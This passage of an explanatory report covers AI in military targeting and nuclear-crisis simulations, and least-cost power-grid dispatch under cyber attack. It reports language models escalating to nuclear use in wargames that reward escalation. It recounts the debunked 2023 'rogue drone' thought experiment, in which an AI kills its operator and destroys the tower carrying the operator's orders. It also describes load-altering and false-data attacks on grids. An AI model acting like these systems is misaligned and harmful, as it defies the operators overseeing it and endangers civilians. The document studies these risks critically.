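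The Pentagon says the strike remains under investigation, and a senior administration official said the United States does not target civilians. United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, because the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to delay the internal report until after the elections. The account of the report's findings therefore comes largely from unnamed officials.

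According to the Los Angeles Times, the planners of the opening strikes had to find targets that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. A day after those strikes, an Iranian drone killed six US Army Reserve soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes an Army report that calls the wider Iranian barrage the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War.

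People had anticipated retaliation, so a formula that ignored it is not to blame. The Pentagon had moved most of its personnel out of Kuwait beforehand, and US forces intercepted most of the attacks. Soldiers at the post said they had seen intelligence showing that it was on an Iranian target list. Critics say the Army did too little about the threat. Some survivors and bereaved families dispute the Army report's conclusion that every effort was made to prevent loss of life.

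### The "rogue drone" of 2023

One of the best-known stories about a military AI with a bad objective describes something that never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that scored points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. In his story, the drone killed its operator for telling it to hold fire. After its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets and social media users presented the story as the result of a real simulation.

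Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that the Air Force said it had run no such simulation. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, although he considered the outcome plausible.

Like the office robot and its vase, the story shows why forbidding one harmful shortcut is not enough, but it is not evidence of how any actual drone behaves. It also assumes a system that can work out that its operator is limiting its score and then attack the operator, which is far more than a weapon-assignment program can do.

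### Whether commanders and law supply what is missing

Militaries can reply that the software only proposes targets, while people consider whatever it leaves out, including whether to risk a war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, said that AI tools help commanders decide faster but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire, are the best support for this reply. A government that fears escalation can forbid strikes on launchers across a border. That removes option B from the interceptor example without anyone having to estimate how bad a war would be. But such a constraint works only if somebody foresees the dangerous option.

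The law of armed conflict requires forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. A strike on a launcher in an empty desert would easily pass this test, however likely it was to widen the war. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that, under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or anger a country whose support a peace settlement would need.

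The British doctrine makes someone responsible for weighing the wider consequences, but that person may not have time to do it. If a review took ten minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours. Ten reviewers could each do their share in about 17 hours, but one reviewer would have to work for about seven days without a break. Summers argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of human oversight at machine speed, and that they should redesign it instead of abandoning it.

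The historical cases give mixed evidence on whether human oversight prevents these errors. Petrov supplied knowledge that the warning system lacked, but he had to break protocol to do it. The Patriot crews in 2003 could have stopped their system, but their training encouraged them to trust it. The Minab site went through several stages of human review. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that people remain responsible for mistakes when they use AI, but that AI can make them feel this responsibility less, which may leave them more willing to use force. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons but does not require anyone to control them in real time. A later section covers the review rules.

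Reviewing targets separately can also miss a risk that builds up over a campaign. Suppose each of 1,000 strikes independently has a one in 10,000 chance of bringing another country into the war. A commander could reasonably approve any one of them, but the chance that at least one brings another country in is almost 10%. Somebody has to be responsible for this total risk, because it doesn't appear in the score for a single engagement or the file on a single target.

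## What simulated crises show about AI and escalation

Crises between nuclear powers are too rare to show how an AI system would behave in one, so researchers simulate them. They cast a language model as a leader or adviser and record how far it escalates. In most of these experiments, at least some models readily threaten or use force. But the results change with the goal, the scoring and the wording, so they are better evidence of how objectives affect a model's behaviour than of what it would do in a real war.

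### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash competed in two-player games as the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

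On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action and announced an intention. It then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, without seeing the opponent's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. Payne scored each action for severity, from −95 to 1,000, but showed the models only the descriptions.

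Nuclear signalling starts at 125, where a side announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. Tactical use starts at 450, with a strike on a military target. Strategic threats, which put cities at risk, start at 850, and full strategic war is 1,000. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | Strategic war |
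|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Press reports often confuse these levels, partly because 95% appears twice in the paper. Both sides signalled in 95% of games, and at least one side reached the tactical-use level in 95%. Strategic threats occurred in 76%. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure for signalling, while Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* begins by reporting nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Computer Weekly also attributes Gemini's 79% figure for tactical use to GPT-5.2.

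Even as an estimate of use, 95% may be too high. Payne's category covers every action at 450 or above, including two threats, at 850 and 950, that don't involve firing a weapon. Each game also has about 31 decisions. If they were independent, a 9% chance of reaching 450 at each one would be enough for 95% of games to reach it at least once.

Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulates accidents. Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 had chosen a set of tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in the other, and the program turned both into all-out war. A blog post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only make actions more severe. The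 accidents happened 46 times, and some of Payne's totals include them as the models' own behaviour.

The accidents don't explain why the models never chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Nuclear use rarely made an opponent back down. After one side reached the tactical-use level, the other de-escalated less than a fifth of the time.

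### What the games rewarded

Payne's scoring rule favours escalation. On each turn, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a side wins outright when its territorial lead reaches 5 points. The program scores a strategic threat as a much milder one unless either side has already reached the tactical-use level. Nuclear combat destroys forces on both sides, but civilian deaths do not affect who wins.

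Under the scoring rule, a side that holds back while its opponent escalates automatically loses ground. Payne treats Claude's success in games without a deadline as support for the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who argued that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage. But the scoring rule already assumes this, so Claude's success can't show that Kahn was right about real crises.

Payne assumes that a leader's real goal would be the security of the state, perhaps represented by territory, but acknowledges that the code does not make this explicit. Territory was thus the proxy objective. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was "currently losing on the only victory metric (territory)".

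Deadlines narrowed the proxy further. In 12 of the 21 games, play stopped after a fixed number of turns, between 12 and 20, and whoever held more territory at that point won. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical-use level in 17% of its games and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight. The average severity of Claude's and Gemini's actions barely changed.

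When a simulated crisis has a deadline, the score leaves out everything that happens afterwards, including retaliation that a real government would have to face. In a race for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn, launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Its reasoning was that a strike could invite retaliation but that the alternative was certain defeat.

Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, because the games with deadlines also used more alarming scenarios. One briefing warned that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini deliberately chose strategic war on turn 4 of this scenario. In another game with the same briefing, Claude opened by pulling its forces back because it doubted the intelligence. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in early rounds of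 this scenario when the program did not enforce the deadline, but he gives no figures for this fairer comparison.

### Other measures of escalation

Older models also escalated suddenly. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which tested five models. In each simulation, a model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Escalation occurred under all three starting conditions, with no predictable pattern. In rare cases, it ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

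Simulations of whole conflicts produce few independent results, because each decision affects the next. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI instead asked eight models for single decisions. They varied the country and wording of 151 scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts, and ran each prompt five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

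The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use more often than any other model, but only 1.9% of the time. It was also the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58%.

The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In an earlier set of foreign-policy questions, CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* found that eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. A weak state and a strong one may have good reasons to act differently, so these differences are not necessarily mistakes, but a government should know about them before it asks for advice.

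Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured harm to civilians in 90 simulated conflicts across three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 playing nations. All three models attacked civilian targets, which the law of armed conflict forbids, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. A score for the civilian casualties the models' actions would cause rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

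Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. These were ordinary commercial models, and a military version might behave differently. But the rise over time suggests a short test could understate the harm a model would allow in a long conflict.

### Experiments that changed the goal

Very few experiments have changed the stated goal and measured the difference. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe one informal attempt. They had AI players run Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed nations with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own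 terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

This is what we would expect if the omission in the objective caused the escalation. An instruction to settle a dispute on one side's terms includes what there is to win but not the harm a nuclear war would do. But the evidence is thin, because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's picked from a list, and League and Dawson do not know which difference made their early games calmer.

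They propose an experiment that could settle the question. It would use one model and one scenario, and separately vary whether the player receives a goal or sets its own, and whether it writes its moves or picks them from a list. They estimate this would take a few hundred runs, far fewer than the roughly 380,000 responses Jensen and colleagues collected.

Jensen and colleagues varied the stakes while keeping the goal the same. They gave the models every escalation scenario both with and without two extra sentences, one stating that the state's survival was in danger and one raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models made nuclear choices more often when the sentences were included. Because the sentences always appeared together, the result does not show whether those models were reacting to the danger or to the mention of a nuclear strike.

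### Whether a language model has an objective function

A weapon-assignment program scores each option with a formula, but a language model in a crisis has no formula for scoring the ways the war could end. Its developers did use objectives in training, first to make it predict text and then to make it produce answers that do well with people or on other tests. Whatever goal it pursues in the crisis comes from that training and from the prompt.

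Payne nevertheless suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines reflects "a different objective function", one that puts avoiding escalation above winning. He thinks training on human feedback may have produced it, but accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines makes the idea harder to test. A single objective that values restraint only while there is time to recover could explain both patterns, but an objective with enough such conditions can fit almost any behaviour.

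A system with a fixed objective should give the same answer to the same question. In the escalation scenarios that Jensen and colleagues used, all five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of prompts. Some of this variation comes from the method, because the researchers shuffled the options and used a setting that makes answers vary. But answers also vary with language. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a single decision in a conflict between two fictional nations and changed only the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. The war would be the same in either language, so an objective that scored only outcomes would have ranked the options the same way.

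A language model's prompt gives it a rough objective, and training fills some of the gaps. GPT-5.2 limited its tactical strikes to military targets and avoided cities, although sparing civilians did not improve its score. The weapon–target formula cannot account for anything it leaves out, but an analyst can read it and see what is missing. With a language model, the analyst has to find the gaps by testing, and the results may change if the prompt sets a deadline or is translated.

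### Criticisms of the simulations

The blogger stzifkas (2026) objects in *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* that Payne's games show how a trained text system behaves when playing a role and cannot show how a leader behaves under pressure. The language experiment gives this objection some support. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision became a move in an academic game. A game can therefore draw out choices that a model would refuse to recommend as an adviser.

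Panda and Reddie (2026) make a related criticism in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games between language models produce data only about language models. They also doubt that the escalation is surprising. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and private doubts rarely reach the training data.

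League and Dawson agree that the games mainly describe the models, but think this is worth knowing if leaders will take advice from those models. In their own Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened, which suggests that the model was reproducing the historical record. But training data alone cannot easily explain why the models in their nuclear games found peaceful ways out until one of them received a goal.

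Militaries already use language models to advise human strategists, Payne told Axios in response to the objection that nobody would let a chatbot launch missiles (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), he predicts that the models will soon influence combat decisions lower down the escalation ladder. This justifies studying them, but a game in which a model commands a country poorly represents a situation in which it writes a briefing.

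A more serious weakness is that no people played Payne's game. He contrasts the models with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but human players might have used them too under a scoring rule that rewards escalation. League and Dawson note that wargames generally push human players towards action. Max Lamparth and colleagues made a better comparison by putting 214 national security experts and several language models through the same simulated US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. But that game had no nuclear options, so it offers little evidence on whether people would be more reluctant than the models to use nuclear weapons.

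Developers have since released newer versions of the models in all these experiments. Payne expected this, and points out that an older generation of the three companies' models had shown similar styles in an earlier study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or exploit each other. That is some reason to think the styles persist. But the percentages come from particular versions playing under particular rules, so a military should not assume they apply to the model it is about to buy.

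### How people respond to AI advice

An AI system's advice affects a crisis only if people act on it. *AI nuclear integration* put 113 people in a position similar to Stanislav Petrov's in 1983. An AI system indicated that a nuclear attack was likely, while the other early-warning data suggested it was not. The study found evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own reasoning.

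However, *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that found strong distrust of an algorithm's military advice, especially when following it would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the advice reduced the distrust. The two results may be compatible, because people may find it easier to reject a recommendation to cause harm than a warning that harm is coming. If so, human review would protect better against a reckless strike than against a false alarm.

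Neither experiment measured how AI advice changes experienced officers' decisions to escalate. Defense One (2026) describes a study that compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public, but their task was to identify targets.

 

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports crisis games from 2023 whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. The games varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, but did not vary the advice players received.

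### The case that AI does not drive escalation

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* presents a study that the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, using expert interviews, scenarios and a workshop. It concludes that escalation depends on the choice of target, the physical damage and the number of casualties, and that attacking with AI does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear use.

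Workshop participants considered how NATO might respond to a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They regarded a nuclear burst designed to disable electronics as highly escalatory and politically unacceptable. These experts made their judgements in calm conditions, and people might choose differently during an attack. Payne's games do not contradict the workshop's findings, because Payne tested what AI players would choose, while the workshop asked how people would react to an attack that used AI.

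The two views are also compatible in another way. If escalation depends on the damage done, a system that leads a force to hit more targets, or more provocative ones, can widen a war even if the enemy never learns that AI was involved. The Atlantic Council accepts that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for error and miscalculation. It also describes a less likely but more dangerous future in which AI-enabled weapons provoke an adversary into using nuclear weapons.

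*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI could even make crises safer by showing leaders where escalation tends to get out of control. Militaries are exploring similar uses. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO wargame set in the Arctic that tested whether AI could usefully play the opponent. An AI opponent could help with the fixed-opponent error, because it would react to each of the planners' moves. But it would have to be realistic. Planners who practised against an opponent that never made concessions could conclude that offering a way out is pointless, and stop offering one to real adversaries who might have taken it.

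## How least-cost grid operation can make an attack more damaging

Grid operators can make an error similar to that of military planners who assume a fixed opponent. They set the output of power stations to minimise cost for the demand they expect. The standard formula has no term for someone who deliberately changes that demand or falsifies the data about it. The cheapest setting can load important lines to their limits, leaving no room for a sudden change. In simulations, operators can buy protection for a few per cent of their running costs. But ordinary reliability rules already stop many attacks, so it is unclear how much extra protection is worth buying.

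### The economic dispatch calculation

Operators usually choose a day ahead which power stations will be available. During the day, a calculation called economic dispatch sets how much each one produces. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices*, give a standard version. Station i produces pᵢ at a cost of cᵢ(pᵢ), and the operator minimises

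Σᵢ cᵢ(pᵢ)

subject to three conditions:

- total supply equals total predicted demand, so Σᵢ pᵢ = Σⱼ dⱼ
- each pᵢ lies between that station's minimum and maximum output
- the flow on each line stays within its limit, so |fₗ| ≤ Fₗ.

Once supply and demand at every point are set, physics determines how much power each line carries, so the operator cannot choose the flows directly. The version of the least-cost problem that includes line limits is also called optimal power flow.

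Suppose a city needs 150 megawatts (MW). A small plant in the city can produce up to 30 MW at $10 per megawatt-hour. A distant plant charges $20, but the line from it can carry only 100 MW. A large plant in the city can produce up to 120 MW at $50. The cheapest solution takes 30 MW from the small plant, 100 MW from the distant one and 20 MW from the large one, for $3,300 an hour.

The line is now full, because every megawatt it carries replaces power at $50 with power at $20.

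### What the N-1 rule covers

Those conditions prevent overloads only while all the equipment works. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must also survive the loss of any one component. Control-room software simulates these outages one at a time. If an outage would push a line close to its emergency limit, the software adds a constraint to the dispatch calculation. Engineers call the calculation with these added constraints security-constrained economic dispatch.

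The rule does not cover an attack that disables several components at once, and extending it to every combination would be impractical. Researchers often use a synthetic model of the Texas grid with 3,210 lines and transformers, which gives 3,210 possible single outages, about 5 million pairs and 5.5 billion groups of three.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's reliability standards. According to its paper *Cyber-Informed Transmission Planning* (2023), the grid can withstand the loss of one or two elements at any time, but its designers did not plan for the compromise of many. The planning standard treats cyber attacks as extreme events, so planners who find that one would cause a serious problem do not have to fix it. Utility Dive quotes NERC as saying that the industry does not generally study coordinated cyber attacks as standard practice.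 NERC proposed that planners define attack scenarios, simulate them like other failures and, where the results are unacceptable, strengthen either the network or its security.

### How a sudden change in demand overloads a line

A load-altering attack switches many hijacked appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, on or off together. The attacker does not need access to the grid's control system. Soltan and colleagues assume the attacker can change demand at each point in the grid only up to a cap, and they look for dispatch settings that withstand every change within those caps. The protection from such a setting therefore does not depend on the attacker's skill.

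A jump in demand first lowers the grid's frequency, the rate at which its alternating current oscillates, because generators slow down as they supply the extra power. If they slow too much, protective equipment disconnects them and a large blackout can follow within seconds. Operators guard against this by keeping enough spare generating capacity and heavy rotating machinery, whose momentum slows the fall in frequency.

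If the grid gets through this stage, automatic controls raise the stations' output until supply matches demand again. Physical laws determine which lines carry the extra power, and some may end up above their limits. Circuit breakers usually disconnect an overloaded line to keep it from overheating, but losing the line can start a cascade. Operators can correct the flows by changing the stations' output, but they don't start until minutes after the attack.

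In the city example, suppose demand jumps by 8%, or 12 MW. The small plant is already at full output, so the other two each produce 6 MW more, and the line carries 106 MW. If a breaker disconnects the line, the city's own plants can supply at most 150 MW of the 162 MW the city needs. If the line had been carrying 90 MW beforehand, the same jump would have done no harm.

The worst case is harder to find on a real network because extra demand in two places can push power in opposite directions along the same line, and the two flows partly cancel out. Testing the grid with all demand at its highest can therefore miss the worst case.

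### The SAFE and IMMUNE algorithms

Soltan and colleagues developed two algorithms that find a dispatch setting in which no line overloads after the automatic response. The algorithms differ in how they predict that response.

SAFE requires every station that takes part in the automatic response to keep enough spare capacity for its full share. Each station's response is then a fixed proportion of any change in demand, so SAFE can calculate in advance the largest extra flow on each line. It subtracts this amount from the line's limit and solves the dispatch problem once with the lower limits.

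In the city example, each of the three plants would cover a third of the 12 MW. SAFE therefore keeps 4 MW free on the line and holds the small plant 4 MW below its maximum. This leaves some of the cheapest power unused.

IMMUNE lets stations run at full output. It solves the ordinary dispatch problem, then calculates the worst extra flow on each line from that starting point. If a line would overload, it lowers that line's limit and solves the problem again, until none would. In the example, the small plant stays at 30 MW and the line needs 6 MW of spare capacity, because only two plants respond.

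| Setting | Small city plant | Distant plant | Large city plant | Cost per hour | Line flow after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least cost | 30 MW | 100 MW | 20 MW | $3,300 | 106 MW |
| SAFE | 26 MW | 96 MW | 28 MW | $3,580 | 100 MW |
| IMMUNE | 30 MW | 94 MW | 26 MW | $3,480 | 100 MW |

Soltan and colleagues tested both algorithms on a standard 39-node model of the New England grid, where the unprotected setting costs $41,264 an hour. The next table shows how much more the protected settings cost, depending on how far an attacker can raise or lower demand at each node.

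| Change in demand | Extra cost with SAFE | Extra cost with IMMUNE |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 6% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 7% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 8% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| 9% | no solution | 5.3% |

According to the paper's introduction, protection against an 8% change adds no more than 6% to the cost with SAFE and 2% with IMMUNE. The IMMUNE figure is slightly too low, since the detailed results give 2.7%. With IMMUNE, protection against an 8% change costs about 15 times as much as protection against a 5% change.

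Results differ between grids. On a 30-node test grid, the ordinary least-cost setting was already safe against a 22% change, so protection added no cost. Against a 30% change, SAFE found a solution and IMMUNE did not, the opposite of the result for a 9% change on the New England grid.

These figures probably do not apply to a real control room. Both grids are small, and the calculations use a simplified, linear model of power flow. More importantly, the unprotected setting keeps flows within line limits but does not follow the N-1 rule. A grid that follows the rule already has some spare capacity, so its ordinary setting should be safer than the one in the study, and further protection may cost less.

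### Correcting an overload afterwards

Where full protection is too expensive, an operator can let lines run above their limits for a short time and correct the flows within minutes. This works only if a safe setting exists for whatever demand the attack produces, and the operator has to check that in advance. Checking every extreme case is impractical. Soltan and colleagues calculate that a 57-node grid would need about 2⁴² tests, or more than 4 trillion, so they test simple rules for resetting the stations instead. If one rule works for every change in demand, the grid is safe. If none does, the grid may still be safe.

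Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, search for the smallest change in demand that would leave the operator with no workable setting. Their method calculates upper and lower bounds on this change and narrows the gap between them. The result measures how robust a grid is, and they suggest using it to check both machine learning systems and cybersecurity.

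A grid can do well on this measure and still be fragile in the first few seconds. In the city example, the three plants and the line can together supply 250 MW, so the operator can find a setting that works unless demand rises by more than 100 MW. But the least-cost setting already runs the line at its limit, so any increase in demand overloads it until the operator steps in.

### False data on a grid that follows the N-1 rule

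An attacker can also leave demand alone and falsify the measurements that operators rely on. The dispatch calculation then responds to conditions that do not exist. Researchers study this with attacker–defender models, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The attacker chooses false data, a, to maximise the damage:

max over a of damage(a, p*(a)),

where p*(a) is the least-cost dispatch that the operator's software would choose after receiving that data. The model's attacker avoids the fixed-opponent error, because it takes the operator's response into account. A dispatch that follows a known formula makes that response easier to predict.

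Suppose the line to the city is carrying its limit of 100 MW, but false readings show only 94 MW. To minimise cost, the dispatch calculation fills the apparent gap with another 6 MW of cheap power, which overloads the line. The control room then sees a line at its limit, while the real line carries 106 MW.

*Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the N-1 rule prevents this. The test used a synthetic 2,000-node Texas grid and assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the operator's software. Before the attack, the software listed 25 cases in which a line or transformer would be close to its emergency limit after another component failed. False data could turn 8 of the 25 into overloads, none of which appeared on the operator's screens.

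However, all 8 overloads also required the other component to fail. The researchers found no attack that, with everything else working, both overloaded a line and had a realistic chance of escaping notice.

A year later, the same team presented the same 8 cases as reassuring in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks to Cause Physical Consequences* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). They point out that the attacker would have to cause the extra failure or wait for it. Anyone able to disable a line could probably shut down the system by disabling several, without false data. In one example, the attacker also had to control measurements across almost half the grid. Most of the overloads were below 10%, and a line takes time to heat up, so operators might repair the original fault before the line overheated.

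The 2020 paper also tested attacks designed for an operator that only minimises cost within line limits. They caused no overloads, even at peak demand. The N-1 constraints had kept the targeted equipment well below its limit, so no line was full enough for the false data to cause an overload. This is good evidence that spare capacity kept for accidents also helps against attackers.

The more worrying result is that false data can remove N-1 protection without anyone noticing. Power still flows, but the grid can no longer survive a failure that operators believe it can survive. The loss matters most if an ordinary fault happens at the same time.

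Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025) also note, in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, that N-1 design makes grids resilient to large changes in demand, so damaging attacks are hard to find. They simulated attacks on a model of Great Britain's transmission network published by its operator. Batteries that respond within about a second increased the size of the shock the simulated grid could absorb. Such batteries could therefore offer some protection without requiring the operator to run more expensive power stations all the time, though the batteries cost money too.

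### Protecting equipment instead of changing the dispatch

An operator can also leave the dispatch alone and make selected equipment harder to attack. This adds another level to the attacker–defender model. The defender first chooses which components to protect, the attacker then disables some of the others, and the operator finally adjusts the stations to keep as many customers supplied as possible:

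min over protection of (max over attacks of (min over dispatch of lost load)).

The inner calculation minimises lost load, the amount of demand that goes unsupplied, and ignores fuel costs.

Solving all three levels together is slow, and the whole calculation must be repeated whenever demand or the budget changes. Tönges, Härtel and Braun (2025), in *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience*, therefore split it into two steps. They first list several hundred of the most damaging attacks on a grid, each disabling up to four components. Protecting any component in an attack rules out that attack, so they then use a second program to choose the components whose protection rules out as many attacks as possible, starting with the worst.

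Suppose the four worst attacks, starting with the most damaging, disable components A and B, A and C, B and D, and C and E. If an operator can protect only one component, the best choice is A, which rules out the two worst attacks. If it can protect two, the best choice is B and C, which rules out all four. An operator that had already protected A would have to protect both B and C as well to get the same result. Tönges and colleagues found the same pattern on a 30-node test grid, so a utility that expects its budget to grow should plan for the larger budget from the start.

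In the test grids with a connection to an external network, protecting a single component roughly halved the load lost in the worst remaining attack. More heavily interconnected grids needed a larger budget to reduce the loss substantially. The model assumes that protection always works, which no lock or security software can guarantee. But unlike SAFE and IMMUNE, this approach does not force the grid to use more expensive power every hour.

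### Putting cyber risk into the cost

SAFE and IMMUNE treat resilience as a constraint. The alternative is to add a penalty for cyber risk to the objective, as the delivery planner's designer could do with crash risk. Sohag, Dina and Wollega (2026) try this in *Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations* with an intrusion detector, which is software that classifies grid data as normal or as a sign of an attack.

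Their method assigns a penalty to each missed attack and each false alarm, and charges it to one of the generators. The dispatch calculation then minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ (Cᵢ + αMᵢ + Tᵢⱼ) xᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the power that generator i sends to customer group j, Cᵢ is the generating cost per unit and Tᵢⱼ is the transmission cost. Mᵢ is generator i's share of all the penalties, and α sets how heavily cyber risk counts. Generators with a larger share become more expensive on paper, so the calculation tends to use them less. The program then retrains the detector and repeats the process 100 times.

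The largest cost reduction was 0.19983% on a dataset with two generators and 0.07376% on one with seven. These small gains are hard to interpret because the reduced cost includes the method's own penalty. The program also keeps the best result from the baseline and the 100 rounds, so its result can never be worse than the baseline.

The penalty also doesn't reflect the total number of attacks the detector misses, because Mᵢ is a share and the shares always add up to 1. Suppose two generators produce 60 MW and 40 MW, and α is $10. If they have equal shares, the penalty is 5 × 60 + 5 × 40 = $500 an hour. If retraining shifts the shares to 40% and 60%, the penalty falls to 4 × 60 + 6 × 40 = $480, even if the detector makes as many mistakes as before. Halving the detector's mistakes for every generator would leave the penalty unchanged.

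In the seven-generator dataset, the method attributes each mistake to the generator with the highest output relative to its own normal level. That generator may not be the one under attack, so the penalty is a weak proxy for cyber exposure. The study shows that a designer can add such a penalty to the formula, but it does not simulate an attack on the resulting dispatch, so it provides no evidence that the penalty makes the grid safer.

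### Official warnings

In 2024, the US Department of Energy warned that poorly defined objectives could lead AI systems to put economic gain above reliability. Economic dispatch already aims to minimise cost, and it works safely as long as its constraints cover reliability. The danger is greatest from threats that no constraint covers, such as a coordinated attack, because the calculation leaves them out. The warning describes a possible failure, and most of the evidence for it in dispatch comes from simulations like those above.

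Later official action has concentrated on keeping attackers out. In March 2026, the US energy regulator approved a new security standard, CIP-003-11, to reduce the risk of a coordinated attack through many systems that are individually unimportant. *CIP Roadmap* (Georgoulis) reports a NERC finding from January that the grid increasingly depends on such systems. The standard adds controls such as authentication for remote users (Federal Register, 2026). These controls make an attack less likely to succeed, but they do not change how much spare capacity the dispatch leaves if one does.

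### Whether constant protection is worth its cost

The main objection to SAFE and IMMUNE is that operators pay for them every hour, while attacks are rare. *Mitigating Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids Using Cyber-Resilient Economic Dispatch* (Chu, Lakshminarayana and colleagues, 2022) makes this case. (The lead author, Zhongda Chu, is not the Chu of the Texas studies.) The paper adds that operators cannot know an attacker's abilities in advance, so constant protection has to be designed for the worst case and costs more than most attacks would justify.

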